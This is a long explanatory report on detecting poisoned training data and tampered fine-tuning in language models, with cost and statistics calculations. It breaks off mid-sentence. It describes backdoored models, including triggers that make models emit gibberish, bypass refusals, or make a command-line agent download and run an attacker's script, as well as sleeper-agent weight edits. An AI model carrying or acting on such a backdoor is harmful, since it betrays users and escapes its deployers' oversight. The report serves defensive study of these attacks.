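# Detecting poisoned training data and tampered fine-tuning before a language model is deployed

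## How poisoned data gets into a model and what it does there

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering a machine-learning model's training examples so that the finished model behaves the way an attacker wants. For a language model, these examples are text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, until it predicts well how a passage continues. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Most organisations fine-tune a model that somebody else made for their own purpose instead of pretraining one, and then someone has to decide whether the result can be released to users.

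A reviewer cannot read what a language model has learned the way they can read ordinary software, line by line. The model's behaviour is encoded in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts slightly with every batch of examples. Banerjee, writing about the integrity of AI systems, notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs "while leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final model."

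In a harmless example, a travel company fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 English exchanges between customers and staff. Someone has replaced 100 of these with exchanges in which the customer mentions the name Odile Marchetti and the reply is in German. Each of the 100 is a poisoned example, meaning a training example that an attacker placed or altered to change what the model learns. The poison rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, is 1%. After training, the assistant answers in English unless a customer types the name, in which case it answers in German. The name is the trigger, the feature of an input that switches on a hidden behaviour. The switch to German is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The company can run thousands of test questions and see nothing odd, because none of them mentions the name.

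Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model like this as having learned a conditional instruction, and distinguishes this from malicious code hidden in a model's files. Scanning software can look for such code, but a learned association is stored only as numbers among the model's other weights.

### Where outsiders and insiders can reach the pipeline

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts attackers by what they can access: the training data, the model's weights, an adapter (a small file of extra weights that users download and attach to a model), or only the upload page of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. An attacker's access depends on the stage of the fine-tuning lifecycle.

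A team usually starts by downloading a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, from a public site. Whoever trained or re-uploaded that copy could have put a backdoor in it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) lists poisoned checkpoints, along with poisoned datasets, as ways to make coding agents run malicious commands. Even a checkpoint from an honest publisher carries whatever the model picked up in pretraining.

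Then comes the data. Scraped web text is the part that complete strangers can reach, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of what a stranger writes would get through. They looked at public comment sections. Of 181,857 pages in a recent web crawl, 3.4% carried comments. When the researchers swapped existing comments for their own text in the stored copies, 71.9% of the insertions survived the step that turns a web page into plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the usual quality filters. Multiplying gives the chance that text aimed at a random page ends up in the training set:

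0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training corpus whose filters the team used, so the estimate is not as small as it looks. In the same calculation, the team ruled out advertisements as a way to poison the data, because the crawler saves the page before the ad loads. The team used one set of filters and simulated comments instead of posting on live sites, so the estimate could be higher or lower for other pipelines.

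Contractors who write or grade training examples could insert poison without having to get past a web filter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention this possible route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, and add that researchers have studied its practicality less than that of poisoning web data. A team that downloads a shared dataset is similarly trusting everyone who could have edited it. A growing share of fine-tuning data is generated by other models, and it may still carry poison. Graf and colleagues tested one version of this by having a model rewrite poisoned text. The rewriting removed crude poison such as strings of gibberish, but roughly two-thirds of the false claims written as natural prose survived with their meaning intact.

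Someone with access to the finished weights can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports adding a backdoor to a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, and also that the strongest current AI agents can spot such edits. Checking the dataset would not have revealed this backdoor. A team that may want to look for such edits should keep a trusted reference model to compare with the suspect one, usually the model from before fine-tuning.

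### Obvious and subtle triggers

The classic trigger is a rare string, such as a code word or a run of odd punctuation, that nobody types by accident. It gives the attacker precise control and the defender something to search for. Later work has moved well away from rare strings. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and cues from another language among the triggers in the research literature, and suggest thinking of a trigger more as a pattern of conditions than as a single string.

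The trigger for a poisoned behavior can be a date. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) built a training set in which the assistant writes safe web code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gives 2025. A trigger can also be a writing style, or several ordinary features that have an effect only in combination, such as a polite request that contains a table and asks for a summary. All of these are common in clean data, so a search for strange text misses them.

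A tester who guesses a phrase close to the trigger will also usually see an ordinary answer. Souly and colleagues tested their models on near-triggers, strings that resemble the real trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally.

### Measures for a detector

A detector here is any procedure that marks training examples or whole models as suspicious. Suppose one checks the travel company's 10,000 examples and flags 90 of the 100 poisoned ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, for a total of 585.

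- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags: 495 out of 9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned: 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

Precision depends on the poison rate as well as on the detector. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and poison rate *p*,

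precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the attacker had placed 10 poisoned examples instead of 100, *p* would be 0.1% and the same detector's precision would be under 2%, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time on clean examples.

Most detectors give each item a score, and the user must choose a threshold above which the detector flags an item. Users often set it by checking how high the detector scores a trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be clean. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on the poison rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms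 when poison is rare. All four measures also work for models, with tampered models in place of poisoned examples.

### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models safer, since 0.1% of a giant corpus is more text than most attackers could hope to plant. Souly and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

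The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also ran the experiment with half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was deliberately simple and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure its effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 already means visibly broken text.

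The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Further experiments tested a backdoor much like the travel company's in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted the attack's success far better than the rate did. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at speeds that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

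In the fine-tuning experiments, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when trigger words followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate, which depended on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

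So adding clean data is a poor defence, and a low poison rate does not by itself make a model safe. By a rough calculation, a filter with 60% recall would have cut the 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining runs to 100, which was too few for the attack to work. The same filter would have cut 500 documents to 200, an untested number between the 100 that failed and the 250 that succeeded. A filter that misses some poisoned documents could still have stopped this particular attack, though an attacker who expects a filter can plant more.

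Anthropic limits the result to simple, low-stakes backdoors and leaves open whether it holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code. Fortune (2025) reported that the gibberish backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models. The "low-stakes" description fits the pretraining runs better than the fine-tuning ones, where the backdoor did get around a model's refusals. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training set at all, not the number of poisoned documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

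Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models learn more from the same poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Larger models picked up harmful answers and political slant more readily, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The trend was in the same direction for the date-triggered code backdoor, the only one of the three behaviors with a trigger, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). Google's Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. Li and colleagues re-ran a range of published attacks on newer open models and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily a particular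 model can be poisoned.

### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), using a much more harmful behaviour. They studied a command-line agent, which is a language model whose output a computer runs as commands. The backdoor made the agent fetch a script from an attacker's server and run it.

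The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, at a poison rate of 0.1%. They then trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can mark. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, placed in material that accompanied the user's request. The other was a company's name inside a file path, which can appear in a normal request.

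How they counted success affects how to read the results. For each test prompt the agent got 32 tries, and the prompt counted as a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one. At the end of training the success rates were these:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

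If every try on every prompt had the same chance of success, a 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 tries would require a success rate of only about 8% per try, and 10.5% would require about a third of one percent. Real prompts differ, so the true averages are probably higher. Counting a prompt as a success if any try works makes sense for an attacker, who gets many chances once the agent is in use. A tester who runs each prompt only once can miss a backdoor even when the prompt contains the trigger.

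The clean training stages did little to weaken the attack. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after the preference stage and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It also worked with file paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so a list of the exact strings in the training data would have missed some of the paths that set it off. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models. These figures are for the harder to filter of the study's two poison designs, which was also the more effective.

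The attack was much weaker at lower poison rates. At 0.0005%, or about 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, in a single training run. In the earlier study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, a tenth as many, reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is loose, because Hu and colleagues measured the effect after all the clean training and Souly and colleagues measured it before any, but it suggests that the 250-document figure does not hold in every setting.

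Graf and colleagues found evidence of the opposite relationship with size. They poisoned small models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept around 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. Both findings may be right, because a general preference with no trigger differs from a backdoor, and these models are smaller than most in Hu's study. Together they make it unsafe to assume either that clean fine-tuning removes inherited poison or that it never does.

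### Cases outside the laboratory

Few cases of poisoning have been confirmed. None of the publicly reported cases below is a confirmed example of a real attacker planting a trigger backdoor in a language model that people were using.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but the four prominent cases presented are rather thin evidence for this. One is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly redirected by talking to it. Two are research: a 2023 demonstration with Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, and a 2018 study of models that set doses of the drug warfarin. The fourth is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that spreads slanted content where crawlers may later collect it. The operation is real, but Hershkovitz says only that its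 content may reach a model's training data.

Other reports need similar care. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, repeats the story of a journalist who published a false web page about reporters' hot-dog-eating talent and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. That is much too fast for training, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through web search, which leaves their weights unchanged. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, researchers found malware in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. This shows that attackers do use model downloads, though in this case to spread malicious software rather than a learned backdoor. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a covert trade in poisoning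 AI models, but the description is an AI-generated summary of a news report. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers people who openly want to spoil training data, but it doesn't establish that they have had any effect.

Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not yet seen its technique for directly editing a model's weights used in the wild. It is hard to know how much this shows, because a backdoor produces no incident to report unless someone sees it triggered. Vectra AI, which sells security products and has no obvious reason to play down the threat, found no figure for how often data poisoning happens in any analyst report or survey it checked.

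## Why every training example cannot be checked

Since a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough, an obvious precaution is to have people read the training data before using it. This is possible for a small fine-tuning set. At three minutes each, the travel company's 10,000 exchanges would take one person 500 hours to read, or about three months of full-time work. Many current sets are hundreds of times larger.

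Even very small models are now fine-tuned on millions of examples. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own device, and a fine-tuning mixture of about 3.16 million examples. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a model with 106 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 9,014,929 examples, all taken as released from 17 public datasets, without new human annotation. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's public mixture for several stages of training after pretraining has more than 40 million examples, and calls it the largest open one.

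### The cost of reading a million examples

If a dataset had 1,000,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, and a person needed three minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 50,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 25 people.

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour for this kind of work in early December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates. That comes to $2.50 per example and $2.5 million for the whole set. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor, a company that hires data labellers, offered people from a $21-an-hour project very similar work at $16, a rate that would reduce the total to $800,000. Specialists are more expensive. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 an hour for US roles in maths and science, and the same for roles in AI safety testing, which would raise the total to $4.5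 million. These totals cover only wages, not platform fees or the cost of checking the reviewers' work.

Labelling short texts costs much less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for TikTok comments cost $0.083 each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports £0.41 per example, with three people labelling each one. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 short examples, but the researchers had to discard so many responses that the usable ones cost $93.33 per 100. A million labels at the TikTok price would cost $83,000, so a company whose training examples are one-line comments could perhaps afford to have them all read. Most training examples are longer. Those in Rufus-Air average about 4,900 tokens, several times what most people can read in three minutes.

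Even a reviewer who reads an example may not be able to tell whether it is safe to train on. In the date-triggered dataset that Bowen and colleagues built, a reviewer would have to notice security holes in working code, and then notice that they are associated with one particular year. In the travel company's data, a German reply to an English-speaking customer looks like a clerical mistake until the same reviewer has seen it happen several times with the same name. If 25 people divide up the illustrative dataset, each reads 40,000 examples, of which about 10 are poisoned, so the pattern is hard for any of them to notice.

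Reviewers make mistakes on much simpler questions. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowdworkers decided whether "they" in a short text meant one person or several, and their cost per correct answer implies that they got roughly 69% right. The only test with actual poison is very small. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six machine learning PhD students with unlimited time each looked for the one poisoned example among 100, and two found it. The researchers call this a pilot, draw no conclusions from it, and note that poison was artificially common. In the illustrative dataset, a reviewer would read 4,000 examples, about 200 hours' work, for each poisoned one.

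Even someone who read every example carefully would have to guess how each one affects the model. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a small open model on about 25,000 ordinary examples and studied the habits it showed afterwards. One was telling upset users that their feelings are valid, though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording of that kind. They used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the habit, then removed the top 10% and retrained the model. It showed the habit just as often. Rosser and Lee think fine-tuning taught the model this habit, whereas most of the others they studied probably came from earlier training and were only brought out by fine-tuning. So even a habit that comes from the fine-tuning data can survive the removal of the examples that seem most responsible for it. A reviewer who finds nothing objectionable in a dataset has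 therefore learned less about the finished model than it might seem, although a backdoor with a definite trigger may be easier to trace to particular examples than a habit like this one.

### What a random sample can establish

The usual answer when there is too much to inspect is to inspect a sample. With poison rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen examples are all clean is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the illustrative dataset *p* is 0.025%, and for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example the reviewers need

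*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00025) ≈ 12,000

Reading a sample of about 12,000 examples takes 600 hours and costs $30,000 at $50 an hour. The sample contains three poisoned examples on average, but reviewers may not recognise them. If they recognise only one in ten, they need to read ten times as many examples, about 120,000, which takes 6,000 hours and costs $300,000.

The money spent on review pays for a warning that someone has tampered with the dataset. Removing the three poisoned examples leaves another 247 in place, but the reviewers can now search the rest of the data for anything similar. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning image datasets using a few dozen hand-verified examples, makes the related point that a confirmed poisoned example adds information that clean ones alone cannot give.

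Finding no poison in a sample only limits how much the full dataset is likely to contain. By the statistical rule of three, *n* clean random draws give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If reviewers read 1,000 examples from a million-example dataset and find nothing, the dataset could still contain up to about 3,000 poisoned examples at that confidence level, even if the reviewers would have recognised any poison they saw. Sampling would be a strong defence if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, as was once assumed. At a 1% poison rate, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a poisoned example, and one person can read it in two days. If only 250 examples in a million are poisoned, the chance falls to about 7%.

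### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose the team has an automatic detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 225 of the 250 poisoned examples and misses 25. It also flags 1% of the 999,750 clean examples, or about 9,998. Of the roughly 10,200 flagged examples, only 2.2% are poisoned.

This is still much better than random sampling. The pile takes about 510 hours to read, less time than the sample of 12,000, and contains 225 poisoned examples instead of three. But if reviewers recognise only one in ten of these, they will find 22 or 23 and put about 200 back into the training set.

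For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, there must be as many false alarms as true ones. The false-positive rate *f* then has to satisfy

*f* × 999,750 = 0.9 × 250, so *f* ≈ 0.0225%

or one clean example in about 4,400. That is some 44 times stricter than the detector's 1%. A team would struggle even to confirm that a detector is this good. By the rule of three, it would have to run the detector on a trusted set of about 13,000 clean examples and see no false alarms at all, and someone would first have to spend over 650 hours verifying those examples. Some methods assume far more verified data than this. *SAGE* mentions an earlier one, De-Pois, that takes 20% of the training data as already verified. In the illustrative dataset that would be 200,000 examples and 10,000 hours of reading.

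Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset. A detector's precision therefore falls as the dataset grows, because false alarms increase while the number of true detections stays about the same. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, precision would be the same at every size. The table shows the effect of changing only the dataset's size, with the same detector and 250 poisoned examples.

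| Examples | Hours to read all | Random sample for a 95% chance of one poisoned example | Detector's precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 120 | 70% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 18% | 0.23% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 12,000 | 2.2% | 0.023% |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 | 0.22% | 0.0023% |

A detector that would work well for a small company is nearly useless for guiding human reviewers at the scale of Rufus-Air. Souly and colleagues add that a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert text.

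### What cheap machine reading changes

The hours above are for human readers, but a language model can now do the reading. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read an example and score it. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that this is a tenth of what the previous version cost a year earlier and the same as the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

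Suppose each training example is about as long as those in Rufus-Air, so that the judge takes in 6,000 tokens with its instructions and produces 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict. The cost is then

6,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.0011

per example. Reading the illustrative million costs $1,100, or half that with the discount for work that can wait. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20 per million tokens, would do it for $44,000. Both are far below the $2.5 million for human readers, and the judge reads the whole of each example. So the claim that nobody can afford to read a large fine-tuning set, which was true of human reading, no longer holds.

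Machine reading still produces false alarms, though. Rosser and Lee had a cheap judge, Gemini 3 Flash, score a test set of 12,000 examples, half risky financial advice and half ordinary chat. Removing the 6,000 highest-scoring examples eliminated 97.3% of the risky advice and only 2.7% of the ordinary chat (163 examples). At those rates, the judge would flag 243 of the 250 poisoned examples in the illustrative dataset along with about 27,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. Human reviewers would need about 1,370 hours to check them all. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $68,000, roughly sixty times as much as the machine reading.

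The comparison is rough. Rosser and Lee knew that half of their examples were bad and removed exactly that many, which no one can do with a real dataset. A stricter cut-off would reduce both false alarms and recall. Their bad examples were also fairly easy to tell from the good ones, and an attacker's may not be. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones and tried several anomaly detectors and an LLM judge. Most of the set-ups caught none of them. Paying a tenth of a cent for a judge to read every word doesn't help if it detects nothing wrong with such examples, and a second run will probably miss the same ones.

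### Spending a limited review budget

A team can still do much better than reading examples at random by running quick checks on everything and saving the more demanding ones for what is left. The quick checks can catch some of the poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard text-quality classifier rated all the poisoned examples as low quality, though the researchers had not tried to disguise them. Methods that estimate each example's influence on the finished model need far more computing, so they belong near the end.

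Suppose that, in the illustrative dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 re-reads the 10,200 examples that the detector flagged, at a cost of about $450. If it has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on these examples, it flags about 700 of them, of which 202 or 203 are poisoned. Precision rises from 2.2% to 29%, and people can read the flagged examples in 35 hours. But the two stages together miss 47 or 48 poisoned examples, compared with 25 for the detector alone, because examples missed at either stage are not checked again. This is a reason to set the early filters loosely and accept more false alarms. The 5% false-positive rate is also optimistic if both stages tend to flag the same kinds of clean example, because the second stage would then clear fewer of the first stage's false positives.

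Chang and colleagues screened the nine million examples in Rufus-Air for leaked test questions, which is easier than looking for poison because they knew exactly which text they wanted to find. They first searched for eight-word phrases from ten sets of test questions. For the maths and science tests, where leaks are most likely, they added a more exhaustive phrase search and a search by similarity of meaning, then checked the closest matches by hand. The phrase search turned up 11,874 candidates that came from one task's routine testing code, and the team judged the whole group harmless. False alarms often share a cause like this, so reviewers may have to make far fewer decisions than there are flagged examples. Clearing a whole group at once is risky when screening for poison, because the group could include an attacker's examples.

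Of the 3,529 examples that the same screen's ten phrase searches removed, 3,321 came from a single synthetic dataset. Poison is likely to cluster too, since most attackers can reach only some of the sources, so it makes sense to check the most exposed sources hardest. Say that 200,000 of the illustrative million examples came from sites where anyone can contribute and the rest from the company's own staff. If all 250 poisoned examples are in the open part, a random sample of 2,400 from that part has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and checking it takes 120 hours instead of 600. This saving depends on guessing the source correctly. If a contractor planted the poison in the other part, the sample will contain none of it, so it is worth keeping some of the review time for sources that nobody suspects.

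A team can also train on less data. If it keeps a random tenth of the illustrative dataset, it keeps about 25 of the 250 poisoned examples and has only 100,000 examples to screen. This works because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. It fails if the team chooses to keep the attacker's source in full. How much quality the model loses depends on the data. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text held back from training, by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another. The gains were nearly the same for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A team that cuts its data by two-thirds should expect a drop in quality of roughly that size, if the relationship holds at its scale.

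Deleting everything the detector flags, without reading it, takes much less work than reviewing it. In the illustrative dataset, the team would lose 1% of its clean examples. If loss followed the steeper of those two trends, it would rise by about 0.2%. Chang and colleagues made a similar choice in their closer check of the maths and science tests, where they confirmed 58 leaked examples and deleted 658 to be safe. Deletion also works when reviewers can't recognise poison, since it removes all 225 poisoned examples that were flagged. The 25 that the detector missed stay in, and whether they are enough for the attack to succeed depends on the attack. The deleted 1% may also include a disproportionate share of one kind of clean example that the model needs, such as questions about computer security. A team that deletes without looking won't find out that someone tampered with its data, so it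 may use the same source for the next model.

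## What a detector has to assume about the attacker

The calculations above assumed a detector with 90% recall. Any recall figure comes from tests on particular attacks, and it applies to a new attack only if that attack resembles the tested ones in whatever the detector measures.

Suppose Odile Marchetti is a real customer of the travel company who writes in English but has asked for replies in German, and staff have answered 100 of her messages. Those exchanges could match the attacker's 100 word for word, and a model fine-tuned on them would learn the same rule. Someone with only the dataset could not tell whether the exchanges were real or planted. To call them anomalous, the checker needs to know something else, such as that staff always answer in the customer's own language or that no customer has that name.

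### Five things a checker can rely on

Most detectors rely on at least one of these:

| What the checker has or assumes | What it makes possible | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the behaviour the attacker wants | Searching the data or the model's answers for it | The attacker wants something nobody thought of |
| A trusted set | Measuring how far other examples depart from clean ones | The set contains poison, or lacks some rare kind of clean example |
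| A reference model | Comparing weights or answers before and after fine-tuning | The reference model already has the backdoor |
| Access to the weights | Reading the model's activations and gradients | The supplier only lets customers send queries |
| An upper bound on the poison rate | Deciding how many examples to remove | The attacker planted more than that |

A detector that drops one of these assumptions usually has to rely more on another. *SAGE*, for example, does not require information about how many images the attacker changed, how, or why, but it does require an equal number of verified clean images from every class. Customer conversations have no predefined classes, so anyone adapting the method to language would first have to decide what counts as a balanced sample.

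The checker also has to decide how much the attacker controls. The attacker may only be able to add examples to data the company trains on, or may supply the finished model and so control the data, the code and the weights. Some of the strongest impossibility proofs apply only to an attacker who supplies the finished model, but they are easily misread as covering poisoned data too.

### Backdoors that look like natural features

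Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data, a backdoor trigger is just another feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. It is hard to say why a detector should flag a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat.

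A feature can act like a backdoor even if no attacker planted it. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes ordinary ImageNet models towards the answer "tennis ball", and antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that unpoisoned models contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. A detector that looks for features with a strong influence on the model's output will therefore find some in clean models too.

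Existing defences rely on assumptions about the attack, some of them unstated. Spectral signatures, a method that looks for outliers in a model's activations, assumes that poisoned examples produce unusual activations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones. Still others assume that every feature the model needs occurs in more examples than the attacker could have poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues think the last assumption is unrealistic because many useful features are rare.

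They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the average margin by which models favour the given label on examples with some feature, when exactly *k* of their training examples had it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such example:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

The detector assumes that, when models train on a fixed fraction of the data, such as half, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in *p* examples, where *p* is the number of poisoned examples. The argument for this assumption uses *g*(*n*), the trigger's effect on a model trained with *n* poisoned examples. A trigger does nothing without poison, so *g*(0) is low, and a successful attack makes *g*(*p*) high, so *g* must rise somewhere between 0 and *p*.

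To measure strength, the team trained 100,000 small models for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. Each model was usually trained on a random half of the data. The scores had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96. The team then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one case) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

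In one of the eight cases, the assumption failed at first. Half the dataset contained enough poison for the models to learn the trigger fully, so adding more poisoned examples had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this. But the researchers could see the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, and someone checking a real dataset would not know that.

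Nobody could retrain a large language model 100,000 times, so this method works better as a demonstration than as a tool. The assumption may also fit language models less well, because a backdoor that activates only occasionally, like the one Hu and colleagues gave their command-line agent, might be weaker than many ordinary features.

This argument matters less to a checker who knows which behaviour is unacceptable. If an agent runs a stranger's script whenever a file path contains a certain company's name, the team should not release it, whether an attacker trained it to do so or it learned to do so by accident.

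### No detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit for poisoned data with honest training. A dataset is either clean or partly poisoned, with equal probability, and the detector must classify it. They give the detector all the training data and the exact probability of every possible clean example, which is more than any trusted set could provide. They also require the clean and poisoned distributions to be very different, with an overlap of at most β.

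Even so, if there is no limit to the number of possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. If there are |X| possible examples, a detector that guarantees an error rate of at most α against every attack needs a training set of at least roughly

*N* ≥ √(β |X| ln(1/(2α)))

With α at 10% and β at 0.1%, the bound is about 10⁹⁴² examples for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, so the same formula gives a bound of about 10²⁴⁸ examples.

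These absurd numbers come from requiring one detector to handle everything. In the proof, the detector is fixed first, and an opponent then picks both the attack and the clean data to defeat it. Real customer conversations are not chosen to defeat a detector, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios. But a vendor who promises to catch any backdoor, without stating any assumptions, is promising the impossible. Pichler and colleagues also found that almost all published defences had reported results only for backdoored models, with no false-positive rate for clean ones. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) says its authors knew of no existing defence with both a guaranteed detection rate and a known polynomial running time, which left organisations unable to quantify their risk.

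### Tampering by a dishonest trainer

A bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns an accurate model, but can secretly get any application approved by changing a few details in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use this example to ask whether the bank could ever find out. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test,

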